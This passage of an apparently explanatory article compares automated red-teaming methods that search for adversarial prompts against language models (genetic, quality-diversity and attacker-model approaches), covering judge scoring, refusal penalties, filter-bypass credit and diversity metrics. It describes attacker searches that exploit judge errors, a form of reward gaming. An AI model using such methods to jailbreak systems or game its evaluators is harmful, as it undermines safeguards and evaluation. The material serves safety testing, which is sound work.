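# Search-based test generation for adversarial prompts: genetic, quality-diversity and attacker-model methods compared

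## What is search-based testing, and how does it apply to adversarial prompts?

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a crime, and to avoid some kinds of output, such as abuse, but the training does not always work. An *adversarial prompt* is an input that a person or program has written or found in order to make a model produce output it shouldn't. *Red teaming* means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". People normally do this work, and they can try only so many prompts in a day. Automated red teaming uses a program to search for adversarial prompts instead. Software testers have studied the same problem for decades, because they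 also need to find the inputs that expose a fault when there are far too many possible inputs to try.

The *target model* is the language model under test. Its response depends on the prompt and on settings such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. A *judge* assesses the prompt and response and returns a verdict. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write this verdict as 1 for a successful attack and 0 for a failed one. The judge can be a person, a rule that looks for certain phrases, or another language model.

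The *attack success rate* is the share of tries that succeed, so it depends on what counts as a try. If a prompt draws an unsafe response one time in a hundred, the success rate per attempt is 1%. But a tester can also count per goal, where a goal is one thing the attacker wants from the model, and treat the goal as met if any of *K* attempts succeeds. The rate is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, where *p* is the success rate per attempt. For *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392, that is 98%. The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticized. In it, one method scored 0.89 and its rival 0.31, but the first was scored on 392 responses per goal and the second on one.

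A fair comparison therefore needs a *query budget*, a limit on the number of calls a method may make to the target model. For instance, the method in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) stops after a fixed number of unique evaluations. Other studies fix the running time instead, which favours methods that do little work between calls.

### Why a fixed list of prompts is not enough

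A fixed list of harmful requests, scored by counting refusals, becomes less useful as a safety test over time. In *SSP-Bench*, Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil (2026) found mean scores of 99% or more on the safety tests of one widely used framework and 97.5% on another, which leaves little room to tell models apart. The lists are also public, so later models may have been trained on them. When Deniz and colleagues generated new adversarial prompts, the smallest Gemma 3 model scored 93.8% for safety and the largest scored 85.5%, a gap of 8.3 points, compared with 1.1 points on the fixed tests.

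Some items do not test what they are labelled as testing. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten "political activities" prompts in one published set and judged that complying with one would clearly break the provider's policy, that seven were borderline, and that two were plainly harmless.

Whether a model refuses can also depend on how a prompt is worded. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) gave 97 benchmark prompts to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and both models refused more than 95% of them. The team then applied seven kinds of rewording to make 1,836 variants. Automated classifiers flagged 312 cases in which a model had refused the original and complied with a variant, but human reviewers confirmed only 19. In the rest, the variant had lost its harmful intent or the model had not really complied. Testing only the original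 prompts would have missed all 19.

Moshood and colleagues wrote their variants without looking at how the models responded. That works for seven kinds of rewording but does not scale. Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* that eight prompt features, such as topic, persuasion style and rate of misspelling, with at least five values each, give more than 390,000 combinations. Testing them all at five seconds each would take more than 20 days.

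### The search loop

McMinn's 2004 survey, *Search-based Software Test Data Generation*, notes that nobody can enumerate all the inputs of a program of reasonable size, and that random inputs rarely reach the parts of a program that only unusual conditions trigger. *Search-based testing* treats finding useful test inputs as an optimisation problem. According to tutorial slides for EvoSuite, a tool that generates tests for individual pieces of code, researchers conventionally write a method that constructs test cases, whereas in search-based testing they write a method that determines how good a test case is. This method, called the *fitness function*, scores candidates so that the search can decide which to keep and build on.

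Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri (2025), in *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation*, use a toy program that does something special only when its input *x* equals 42. A random guess among all 32-bit integers has about one chance in four billion of hitting it. Now score each input by its distance from the goal, |*x* − 42|, where lower is better. The search then runs as a loop:

1. Generate some inputs, say 10, 50 and 90.
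2. Run the program on each.
3. Score them: 32, 8 and 48.
4. Select the best, here 50.
5. Vary it slightly, to 47 and 53, and go back to step 2.

The input 47 scores 5 and the input 53 scores 11, so the search moves down from 50 and soon reaches 42. The tester doesn't need to know how to construct the right input, but the score must improve as the input gets closer to it. The search stalls on a *plateau*, where neighbouring inputs all score the same.

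### From programs to prompts

To carry the loop over to language models, Sorokin and colleagues define a search-based testing problem as a tuple (AUT, *D*, *F*, *O*):

- AUT is the application under test.
- *D*, the search domain, is the set of candidate inputs, each written as a vector of *n* numbers, *x* = (*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ).
- *F*, the fitness function, maps each input to *m* scores, *F*(*x*) = (*f*₁(*x*), …, *f*ₘ(*x*)), one for each thing the tester cares about.
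- *O*, the oracle, maps those scores to 0 or 1. An input with *O*(*F*(*x*)) = 1 reveals a failure.

One of the systems they tested, a car assistant, provides a harmless example. A driver asks it for an Italian restaurant rated at least 4. The assistant answers wrongly if it proposes a Chinese restaurant, ignores the rating, or invents a restaurant. The search represents the request as a row of features: venue type, cuisine, minimum rating, politeness, slang, and small disturbances such as a dropped word. Each value becomes a number. If the possible ratings are 3.5, 4, 4.5 and 5, a rating of 4 becomes 0.25. A generator model turns the row into a sentence, and the assistant answers it. One score measures the quality of the reply, and another measures how well the proposed venue fits the request. Both scores run from 0 to 1. The search looks for requests that produce low scores, and the oracle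 counts the reply as a failure when either score is below 0.75.

Adversarial prompts fit the same frame, with unsafe output in the place of a wrong restaurant.

| Software testing | Adversarial prompts | Car assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Program under test | Target model | The assistant |
| Test input | Prompt | A driver's request |
| Fitness function | Graded score for how unsafe the response is | Scores for reply and venue |
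| Oracle | Judge's yes-or-no verdict | Either score below 0.75 |
| Coverage goals, such as branches of the code | Risk categories and styles | Venue types, cuisines, tones |
| Test budget | Query budget | Two hours of search |

The comparison in the coverage row is a loose one. A tool can list every branch in a program, but nobody can list every way a language model may fail. Testers therefore draw up their own categories, and full coverage means only that their tests have reached every category they chose.

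### Where the mapping breaks

A language model can respond differently to the same input *x*, so the score can vary between runs, but the definition writes *F* as a function of the input alone. If a request makes the assistant fail one time in five, a single run misses the fault four times out of five. Ten runs still miss it about one time in ten, and they take ten times as many queries. *ToxSearch* (2025), a method that evolves prompts to draw toxic responses, evaluates each prompt once and optimises that single result, so which prompts survive depends partly on luck.

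Spring and Bawa, in *AI Red Teaming*, a post for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, argue that AI testing belongs inside ordinary software testing and that unpredictability is nothing new. Their example is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that killed several patients in the 1980s because its software had a race condition, a fault that appears only when operations happen to run in the wrong order. They are right that testers already handle chance by repeating the run, but repetition helps only if the tester can recognise a failure.

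Checking outputs is the harder problem, and it is also an old one. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues describe it as a bottleneck that remains despite progress in generating inputs. Some faults are obvious, such as a program crash, but a language model that gives harmful advice returns fluent text that a person or another system has to assess. Barr and colleagues define a "ground truth" oracle that is always right, but add that nobody can know it except in trivial cases. The judge that assesses a model's output is a substitute for this oracle.

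Chouldechova and colleagues work out what the stand-in does to the numbers. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Two equally vulnerable targets (α = 0.5) can get different measured rates even when the judge is right 80% of the time on both. If the judge errs towards "unsafe" on one (TPR 0.9, FPR 0.3), the measured rate is 60%. If its errors are more evenly split on the other (TPR 0.76, FPR 0.16), the rate is 46%. The second target looks safer only because the judge errs differently on its responses.

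Automated judges both raise false alarms and miss successful attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against 6,642 human labels and found them, on average, only slightly better than chance. The human labellers saw only responses that a first judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed the easy refusals, so this result applies to hard cases. The automated evaluator behind the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) rarely raised false alarms but missed 23.6% of the successful attacks that people had identified. *The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) reports that small judge models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, understated attack success more than twentyfold. False alarms are a particular problem for search, because it keeps whatever scores well, including prompts that the judge wrongly counted as successes.

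Finally, a search for adversarial prompts often has less to guide it. A testing tool can compute the distance |*x* − 42| because it can read the comparison with 42 in the program's source code. Sahin and colleagues note that testing with access to the code can do much better than testing without it. A language model has no line of code that determines when it refuses. Some methods use the internals of models whose weights are public, but many targets can be reached only through prompts and responses. The score then has to come from the response, and two flat refusals may look identical even if one of the prompts came much closer to success.

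### Why testers want different failures

If a search returns 100 requests that the car assistant misinterprets, and all of them are slangy requests for Italian food, the developers probably have only one fault to repair. Ten requests that fail for ten different reasons would be more informative. Sorokin and colleagues want diverse failures because they help with debugging and locating faults. Their first framework, described in *STELLAR* (2026), optimised only for failures, and its search concentrated in the regions where failures were most common. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* similarly aims for more varied attacks that still succeed.

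Variety matters less to a tester who only needs to show that a model can fail, because one good example is enough. But many versions of the same attack are little help to a developer who wants to fix the model or learn which kinds of attack still work. Searching for variety also competes with searching for more failures, since queries used to explore unfamiliar prompts take up part of the query budget that could be used where failures are known to be common.

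### Three families of methods

The methods differ mainly in where they store what they have learned from one round to the next.

A *genetic algorithm* keeps a population of candidates. For the car assistant, it might start with twenty random requests, favour those that the assistant handled worst, and combine their features. A polite request for an Italian restaurant and a slangy request for a German bar can produce a slangy request for an Italian restaurant. Small random changes, or *mutations*, introduce values that neither parent had. ToxSearch applies this method to prompts, using a language model as the *mutator* to write new candidates. McMinn warns that favouring the best candidates too strongly leads to premature convergence, in which the population loses its variety before the search has explored much.

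*Quality-diversity search* stores each request in an archive divided into cells. The tester might use a grid with cuisines along one side and tones of voice along the other. A new request competes only with the request already in its cell. A polite request for a bakery that is only mildly misread can therefore stay in the archive, even if slangy restaurant requests fail far more badly. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) applies this method to attacks on language models.

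An *attacker model* is a language model that writes adversarial prompts and stores what it learns either in the conversation or in its weights. In the simpler version, the tester instructs the model to find requests that the assistant misreads, shows it each reply, and asks for a better attempt. PAIR, which Moshood and colleagues summarise, refines prompts this way. In the other version, the tester trains the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each successful attack. OpenAI trained its internal system GPT-Red this way, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details GPT-Red, an AI that attacks its own models* (2026) describes a cycle of sending a prompt, reading the response, dropping what fails and building on what works. A typical risk of this training is mode collapse, where the attacker settles on a few kinds of attack that succeed.

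*AutoPI* (2026), a study of attacks that hide instructions in the material an AI agent reads, also separates attackers trained by reinforcement learning from methods that explicitly seek variety. But these categories can overlap. Sorokin and colleagues use a genetic algorithm that also keeps an archive and rewards distance from it, and reinforcement learning can base part of an attacker's reward on how different its attacks are.

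## How is a prompt scored, and why does search stall?

A search stalls on a plateau, where the score stops changing, even when a solution is only a few steps away. Software testers have studied this problem closely because they can often find the cause in the program's code.

### Distance to a branch

An `if` statement divides a program into two *branches*, one for when the condition holds and one for when it doesn't. Testers usually want a set of inputs that together run every branch. To guide a search towards one branch, they use the *branch distance*, which Sahin and colleagues trace to Korel's work in the 1990s. It is zero when the condition holds and grows as the input gets further from meeting it. For the condition `x == 42`, it is |*x* − 42|, the score that guided the toy search above. For `a < b`, *SHIFT* (Han, Sim and colleagues, 2026) uses *a* − *b* + 1 whenever the condition fails.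 If *b* is 7, the distance is 4 when *a* is 10 and 1 when *a* is 7.

Some conditions sit inside others, and a run that fails the outer condition never reaches the inner one. Neelofar, Smith-Miles and colleagues (2023), in *Instance Space Analysis of Search-Based Software Testing*, describe the *approach level*, which counts the conditions on the way to the target that a run has not reached. Han and colleagues add the two measures together:

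*F* = approach level + (1 − 1.001^(−*d*)),

where *d* is the branch distance at the condition that failed. Suppose a shop's website checks that the customer has logged in, then that the basket isn't empty, and only then whether *x* equals 42. An input that fails at the login has an approach level of 2. An input that passes both checks with *x* = 50 has an approach level of 0 and a branch distance of 8, so *F* is about 0.008. The term in brackets always stays below 1, which means that getting past another condition always counts for more than getting closer to the current one. *F* reaches zero only when the program takes the branch that the tester wants.

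If a true/false score replaces the branch distance, with 0 for a hit and 1 for a miss, then 47, 50 and 53 all score 1, as does every other integer except 42. The simple hill climber that Han and colleagues use as a baseline tries one step up and one step down in each variable, and moves only if a neighbour scores strictly better. Starting from 50, it reaches 42 in eight steps with the branch distance, but with the true/false score it stays at 50 because 49 and 51 score no better.

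Ordinary code often produces this kind of score by accident. A programmer may write `found = (x == 42)` near the top of a function and `if (found)` further down. The variable `found` is a *flag*, which can only be true or false. Because the `if` condition doesn't contain *x*, the branch distance can't measure how close *x* was to 42. Testers call this the *flag problem*. One remedy is *testability transformation*, in which the tester rewrites a copy of the program to restore the numeric comparison, for instance by changing `if (found)` to `if (x == 42)`. The search runs on the copy, and the tester then runs the resulting inputs on the original program.

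Han and colleagues reshape the search space without changing the program. They compress flat regions of the input range so that a single step crosses more of them, and keep a one-to-one mapping between old and new positions so that no solution is lost. This helps a search cross a plateau faster, but doesn't provide a direction to search in.

### Plateaus and peaks

*The Road to VEGAS* (2012) defines a *fitness landscape* as a triple (*S*, *N*, *f*). *S* is the set of possible solutions, *N* lists the neighbours a search can reach from each solution in one step, and *f* gives each solution a fitness, which can be pictured as height. A *neutral neighbour* of a solution has the same fitness as that solution. A *portal* is a plateau solution with at least one fitter neighbour, so a search that accepts only equal or better scores must find a portal to leave the plateau.

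*Neutrality* is the extent to which a landscape consists of plateaus. *Ruggedness* means that neighbouring solutions often have very different scores and that the landscape has many local optima, which are better than all their neighbours but not the best overall. A landscape can be both neutral and rugged, for example if isolated peaks stand on a wide plain.

Since the definition includes the neighbours, a landscape also depends on how the search changes its candidates. A search that adds or subtracts 1 needs eight steps to get from 50 to 42, while one that flips single binary digits can do it in two, by way of 34. The same score may therefore guide one mutation operator well and another badly.

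### How flat are real programs?

Sahin and colleagues measured the landscapes of 23 web services using EvoMaster, a tool that sends sequences of requests to a service and records which branches of its code run. They relied mainly on *random walks*, which start from a random test and mutate it 1,000 times, keeping every change whether or not it helps. EvoMaster recorded the score for each branch at each step. They ran 30 walks and 30 of EvoMaster's own guided searches on every service, scoring 1.38 million tests in total.

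They then calculated six metrics from the sequence of scores. For example, a very short walk that scored 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.7 would have a longest flat run of two steps out of six and contain three flat stretches.

| Metric | What it measures along the walk | Average over 23 services |
|---|---|---|
| Autocorrelation | How closely nearby scores resemble each other | 0.865 |
| Neutrality distance | Longest run of equal scores, as a share of the walk | 0.820 |
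| Neutrality volume | Number of stretches with equal scores, divided by the number of steps | 0.003 |
| Information content | Variety in the changes between rising, falling and level steps | 0.051 |
| Partial information content | Number of alternating rises and falls, divided by the number of steps | 0.004 |
| Density-basin information | Variety among runs that keep rising, keep falling or stay level | 0.022 |

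On average, the longest flat run took up 82% of a walk, and a 1,000-step walk contained only about three flat stretches. The high autocorrelation mostly reflects scores that hardly ever changed, rather than the gentle slopes it would normally suggest. The information content was zero for most individual branches. Services differed, and in one small service the longest flat run averaged only 24% of the walk.

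Branches with flatter landscapes were covered less often. Sahin and colleagues called a branch hard if neither the guided search nor the random walk covered it in at least half of its runs, and 4,437 of the 7,029 branches they analysed were hard. The longest flat stretch averaged 98% of the walk on hard branches, compared with 65% on easy ones. Ruggedness usually makes a search harder, but here it correlated with higher success (rank correlations of about 0.6). On a landscape this flat, any change in the score gives the search some information. But these correlations compare different branches, and scores on easy branches may vary more simply because random tests reach them more often.

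Boolean flags were a major cause of the plateaus. The main analysis left out another 2,008 branches that both kinds of search reached but neither covered. About half (1,032) compare a value with zero, which is how the Java compiler usually translates a true/false condition. Another 722 check for missing values, and some of these may be impossible to trigger with an outside request. Only 195 compare two integers, the one type that gives a search a clear slope. One service, LanguageTool, accounts for 1,462 of the 2,008 branches and just over half of those in the main analysis, so the totals by type are less informative about the other 22 services.

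Part of the flatness also comes from each test calling only some parts of a web service, because every branch in the other parts scores zero. In one service with 168 branches, individual tests affected between 7% and 54% of them.

The study replicated work by Albunian, Fraser and Sudholt (2020), who measured the same six metrics on *unit tests*, which call individual functions directly. Their landscapes also had plateaus, but shorter ones. The longest flat run averaged 11% of the walk on easy branches and 52% on hard ones. A unit test can pass a chosen value straight to a function, whereas a web service test must get it through the interface and any input checks.

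Density-basin information was between 0.87 and 0.96 in the original study but below 0.05 in the replication, and this discrepancy remains unexplained. Sahin and colleagues asked for the original raw data, but the author who replied no longer had access to it. They accept that either study may contain an error. Their main finding does not depend on this metric, because the other five also indicate long plateaus.

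### Twenty refusals

In the fitness landscape of a search for adversarial prompts, each point is a prompt, its neighbours are the rewrites that the mutator can make of it, and its height is the judge's score for the target's response. Suppose the judge scores an unsafe response 1 and anything else 0. If the target refuses all 20 candidates in a round, they all score 0 and the search can only choose among them at random. This happens in 82% of rounds if each candidate has a 1% chance of success (0.99²⁰), but in only 12% if the chance is 10% (0.9²⁰). A yes-or-no score therefore gives the search the least help against well-defended targets.

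The simplest remedy is a classifier that returns a continuous score. *ToxSearch* uses the toxicity score, between 0 and 1, that Google's Perspective API gives to the response. Two harmless responses might score 0.12 and 0.18, and the search can build on the prompt that produced the second. But toxicity here means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable text. A polite reply full of dangerous instructions could score low, and the search would discard its prompt.

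A search can also penalize refusals. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* multiplies a response's moderation score by 0.85 if it looks like a refusal, meaning it is one to four sentences long, ends in a full stop or question mark, and matches one of 78 fixed patterns. The penalty is mild enough that a refusal scoring 0.40 drops to 0.34 and still beats an answer scoring 0.30. Every refusal's score shrinks by the same factor, so refusals keep their order, and only the moderation score can guide the search among them.

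*REPRO* (2026) gives failed attempts partial credit. Its "soft success" score combines four components, including how much the target wrote before it refused, how much of the reply was substantive, and whether it engaged with the topic at all. Prompts with near-misses get a fitness bonus of at most 0.1. The largest weight, 0.35, goes to partial compliance, on the assumption that a model that starts to comply before refusing has come closest to failing. That is plausible, but a prompt that often produces a helpful first sentence followed by a refusal may be a local optimum rather than one rewrite away from success.

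Another option is to ask a language model for a grade. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), a judge gives three marks from 0 to 10: *a* for how well the response matches the attacker's goal, *c* for how harmful its content is, and *d* for how detailed it is. The score is

*a* × (*c* + *d*) / 200.

A response with marks of 10, 3 and 4 scores 0.35. A harmful and detailed response on the wrong subject scores zero because *a* is zero. The multiplication stops an attacker from scoring well by changing the subject, but it also gives every safe refusal a score near zero. If the target refuses all 20 candidates, this judge may guide the search no better than a yes-or-no verdict.

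*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) adds a step to the score for applications that have an input filter in front of the model. A prompt can fail because the filter blocks it or because the model refuses it. If both outcomes score the same, a prompt gets no credit for passing the filter. The paper's method gives blocked prompts the worst possible score and lets refusals by the model score somewhat better. This works much like the approach level in software testing, since it rewards a candidate for getting past one obstacle even if it fails at the next. A separate, strict threshold defines a real success, so the partial credit guides the search without raising the reported success rate.

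### When the search exploits its judge

A search that follows a score more closely finds more of the judge's mistakes. In one task that Liu and colleagues study, an attacker model must write a text that contains a particular piece of personal information, such as a name or phone number, in a form that a detector will miss. The attacker can easily score well by leaving the information out, because the detector then correctly finds nothing and a naive score counts this as a successful evasion. Liu and colleagues therefore give credit only if a separate check finds the required information in the text.

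Judges can also record a success when a reply breaks a rule other than the one under test. In an example that Liu and colleagues made up, the goal is a recipe for chocolate cake, the reply gives someone's email address and phone number, and the judge records a success. When the team reviewed recorded conversations, they confirmed that Claude Opus 4.8, acting as the judge, had credited violations of the targeted policy that never happened. The review doesn't show how common such errors are, and as Liu and colleagues point out, a judge's error doesn't prove that the attacker has learned to exploit it.

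*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) chooses which prompts to keep by comparing responses in pairs instead of giving them numerical scores. It stores one prompt for each combination of risk category and attack style. For each new candidate, a judge model compares the target's responses to the candidate and to the stored prompt, and picks the more unsafe one. Because language models may favour whichever response comes first, the judge repeats the comparison several times with the order swapped, and the majority verdict determines which prompt is kept.

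They give two arguments for this *pairwise comparison*. First, citing Zheng and colleagues (2023), they argue that language models agree with people more often when comparing two responses than when grading one. They consider this especially important in a search, which may learn to exploit a grader. Second, any score on a fixed scale has a maximum. Once a stored prompt reaches it, the search stalls because no later candidate can score higher, however much worse its response is.

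In an appendix, Samvelyan and colleagues test both arguments on Llama 2-chat 7B. They compare their usual pairwise method with a version that keeps whichever prompt has the higher "unsafe" probability according to Llama Guard, a safety classifier. The score-based version had a higher final success rate when measured by Llama Guard but a lower one when measured by GPT-4, because it had overfitted to Llama Guard's scores. It also reached the maximum score quickly and then changed its archive little, while the pairwise version kept replacing prompts.

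This is good evidence that a search can overfit to its scorer, and that scores can reach their maximum and stop distinguishing between prompts. The evidence for pairwise comparison itself is weaker, because the pairwise judge was a general model with 70 billion parameters, while Llama Guard is a specialised classifier. A graded score from the larger model might have worked better than Llama Guard's. Continued replacements also don't prove that the prompts kept improving, because a judge that chose at random would keep replacing them too.

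Pairwise comparison also has limits at the bottom of the scale, where the judge has no basis for ranking two identical refusals. It requires more computation too, with four calls to the judge for every call to the target. And because a comparison only ranks two prompts, the tester still needs a separate classifier to count how many succeed. Samvelyan and colleagues used GPT-4 and Llama Guard for this. On 100 prompts and responses, these agreed with human annotators 81% and 78% of the time, close to the 83% agreement among the annotators, who were four of the researchers. But these figures describe an ordinary sample, whereas a search that optimises for one judge's score will tend to collect the cases that judge gets wrong.

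### One response is a small sample

Chance adds to the problem, because a target can refuse a prompt once and comply with it the next time. If a search tries 20 candidates once each, and each has a 5% chance of success, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. If one does, the search will build on it, although it is no better than the other 19.

Repeating trials makes the estimate of a prompt's success rate more precise, but only slowly. With 25 responses per prompt, the estimate of a true 20% success rate has a standard error of 8 percentage points, so the search can't reliably distinguish it from a rate of 10%. *Value Probes* (2026) has a judge score each response from 0 to 100 three times and uses the median to guide its search. This reduces the effect of inconsistency in the judge's scores but not in the target's responses, because all three scores rate the same response.

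Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation*, propose measuring a prompt's risk across many possible responses. A language model writes its response one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Zhou and Wang force the model to begin with each of the 100 most likely first tokens in turn, and let it complete the response 100 times from each. A judge labels every completion as harmful or not, which gives each opening a risk between 0 and 1. They call this set of values a continuous risk landscape. "Landscape" has a different meaning here than it did above, because it covers the possible openings of responses to a single prompt.

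The method finds risks that a single response would miss. Zhou and Wang looked at plain harmful requests for which the most likely opening never led to a harmful completion in their samples. For 68% of these requests on Gemma 4, 53% on Gemma 3 and 35% on Qwen 3.8, at least one of the other 99 openings led to harm half the time or more. The model would rarely choose many of these openings. On Gemma 4, the average risk of a plain request was 14.2% when all 100 openings were weighted equally, but 3.5% when they were weighted by probability.

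This kind of score could distinguish between 20 prompts that the target refuses, because riskier responses may be almost as likely as the refusal for some of them. The full measurement takes up to 10,000 responses per prompt, or 200,000 for a round of 20 candidates. Zhou and Wang used smaller samples to guide a search. When Gemma 4's response began with its most likely opening, the resulting prompts succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 63% for the best of nine fixed rewordings. The fixed rewordings involved no search, so this comparison can't show how much the richer score contributed. The tester must be able to see the model's first-token probabilities and choose how its response begins, which rules out many commercial models. A single judge still gives each response a yes-or-no verdict, so the judge's errors affect the score.

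### How far does the analogy hold?

Branch distance is computed from the program itself, and the combined score *F* is zero exactly when the program takes the target branch, so a testing tool can stop as soon as *F* reaches zero. A judge's score depends on an interpretation of the response and can count a failed attack as a success or miss a successful one, so a red team still has to check the reported successes.

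The guarantee covers only the goal, so branch distance can still lead a search into a local optimum, just as a judge's score can. But when a testing tool gets stuck at a flag, a tester can find the flag in the code and rewrite it, which is called testability transformation. Language models have no counterpart to this, because nobody knows how to rewrite a model so that it shows how close it came to complying but otherwise behaves as before. Red teamers can change the judge, the mutator or the number of responses they sample, but none of these changes removes the cause of the plateau.

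It is also unclear how flat the landscape of adversarial prompts is. No published study appears to have measured it with random walks, as Sahin and colleagues did for web services. The closest evidence is an appendix plot in *Diversity Helps Jailbreak Large Language Models* (2024), which shows scores staying mostly flat on two tasks while a search refined its prompts. Two tasks are too few to generalise from, and a search that selects its candidates doesn't sample the landscape evenly.

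Studies of related problems suggest that ruggedness may also matter. *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search* (2025) found rugged landscapes with many local optima of similar fitness when language models searched for algorithms. *SAGE* (2026) measured how the accuracy of harmless prompts varies with their distance in meaning, but used only 58 to 96 prompts per task, all from the search's pool of top candidates. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) models repeated attacks mathematically, but it assumes that an extremely rugged landscape separates safe from unsafe responses, so it isn't evidence of ruggedness.

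Ruggedness could be measured properly, but it would take many queries. Researchers would have to mutate prompts at random, without selecting the best, and check that the prompts still pursued the original goal after hundreds of changes. They would also need several responses at each step, because otherwise randomness in the target's responses would look like ruggedness. With ten responses per step, a random walk of 1,000 steps takes 10,000 queries, and 30 walks take 300,000.

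## How is the diversity of a set of prompts measured?

Prompts can differ in wording, topic, strategy and the failure they cause. A set of prompts can vary a lot in one of these ways and hardly at all in the others, and most diversity metrics measure only one or two of them. For the car assistant, "Find me a cheap Italian restaurant" and "Is there an inexpensive trattoria nearby" differ only in wording, while a request for a restaurant and a request for a garage differ in topic. Using slang to try to confuse the assistant is a different strategy from dropping words. Two prompts might also cause different failures, such as ignoring the minimum rating and inventing a venue.

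### Shared words

*Self-BLEU* measures how much the prompts in a set repeat each other's words. It builds on BLEU, a score from machine translation research that compares a text with a set of reference texts:

BLEU = BP × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_N)^(1/*N*)

Here *p*ₙ is the share of the text's *n*-word sequences that also occur in the references, *N* is the longest sequence length considered, and BP lowers the score of texts shorter than the references. Self-BLEU scores each prompt using the other prompts as references and averages the results, so a high value means a repetitive set.

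In a set of two prompts, "find me a cheap Italian restaurant" and "find me a cheap German restaurant", five of the six words and three of the five two-word sequences match. Self-BLEU with sequences of up to two words is therefore √(5/6 × 3/5), or 0.71. If the German request is replaced with a request for a cheap trattoria that shares no words with the Italian one, self-BLEU falls to 0, which indicates maximum diversity, even though both prompts ask for the same thing.

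The score also depends on the size of the set. In a set of 1,000 prompts, each prompt has far more references to match than in a set of 100, so the larger set tends to look more repetitive even if the same method generated both.

A low self-BLEU can't show that an attacker uses several strategies, because changing the topic also changes the words. *VERA-V* (2025), a method for attacking models that read both images and text, reports a self-BLEU of about 0.44 and cites this as confirmation that its attacker has not narrowed to a few kinds of attack. But an attacker that applied one trick to many topics could get a similar score.

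The opposite error is also possible, as Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) found in *PersonaTeaming*. Their mutator rewrites prompts from the viewpoint of an invented person, and their diversity score is 1 − self-BLEU on single words. Averaged over six target models, the score was 0.592 without a persona, 0.553 with a "political strategist" and 0.580 with a "historical revisionist". They attribute the lower scores to vocabulary that comes with the persona, and note that the rewritten prompts were still about as far from the originals as before. That distance doesn't show that the prompts differ from one another, though, because the revisionist persona moves requests into earlier periods of history, so every prompt can end up far from its original while all of them use the same strategy.

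### Distance in meaning

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures the angle between two such lists. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The mean pairwise distance of *n* prompts with embeddings *h*₁, …, *h*ₙ is

*D* = 2 / (*n*(*n* − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(*h*ᵢ, *h*ⱼ)),

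where the sum runs over all pairs. It can recognise that the trattoria request resembles the restaurant request, which self-BLEU can't.

A diversity score based on similarity depends on which prompts are compared. *AutoRed* (2025) uses 1 minus the average cosine similarity, both between generated prompts and between each generated prompt and its seed. Only the first measures how varied the generated prompts are. The second measures how much they differ from their seeds, and it can be high even when the generated prompts are all similar to one another.

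Even with the right pairs, the mean distance can mislead. Suppose a search returns ten prompts in two clusters of five. Prompts in the same cluster are practically identical, and the distance between the clusters is 1. Of the 45 pairs, 25 join prompts from different clusters and the other 20 have a distance of about zero, so the mean is about 25/45, or 0.56. Ten different attacks that all lie 0.5 apart would have a lower mean, even though the first set contains only two different attacks. A search that maximises the mean can therefore score well by collecting near-copies of two very different prompts.

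One remedy is to measure the distance from each prompt to its nearest neighbour. Another is *geometric diversity*, which Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, apply to sets of images. They put the embeddings into the rows of a matrix *V* and calculate

*G* = det(*V* × *V*ᵀ),

which is the squared volume of the shape that the embeddings span. Two embeddings that point the same way span no volume, so near-copies add nothing. For embeddings of length 1, the two example sets compare as follows:

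| Measure | Two clusters of five | Ten prompts 0.56 apart |
|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise distance | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Mean distance to nearest neighbour | 0 | 0.56 |
| Geometric diversity | 0 | 0.025 |
| Distinct attacks | 2 | 10 |

A single exact duplicate reduces a set's geometric diversity score to zero, so testers have to remove duplicates first. Aghababaeyan and colleagues also tried the standard deviation of the embeddings, but noted that it has the same weakness as the mean distance, because a set made of two groups that lie far apart can score higher than one in which every item is different.

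Some methods use these metrics to train the attacker. *TriPlay-RL* (2026) compares each new successful prompt with a pool of earlier successes, and penalises the attacker for self-BLEU and cosine similarity. After such training, a good score on either metric is weak evidence of variety, because the attacker may have learned to change its vocabulary or topic while keeping the same approach.

### Compressed length

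A compression program, such as the one that makes zip files, saves space by storing repeated material only once. Two similar texts therefore take up little more space together than one of them does alone. The *normalized compression distance* (NCD) uses this to compare any two pieces of data:

NCD(*x*, *y*) = (*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))) / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)),

where *C* is the length after compression and *xy* is the two texts joined together. If *x* compresses to 100 bytes, *y* to 120 and the two together to 130, the distance is 30/120, or 0.25. If they take 210 bytes together, it is 110/120, or 0.92.

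Feldt, Poulding and colleagues (2015), in *Test Set Diameter*, extend this to whole sets of tests, using a formula by Cohen and Vitányi. For a set *X*,

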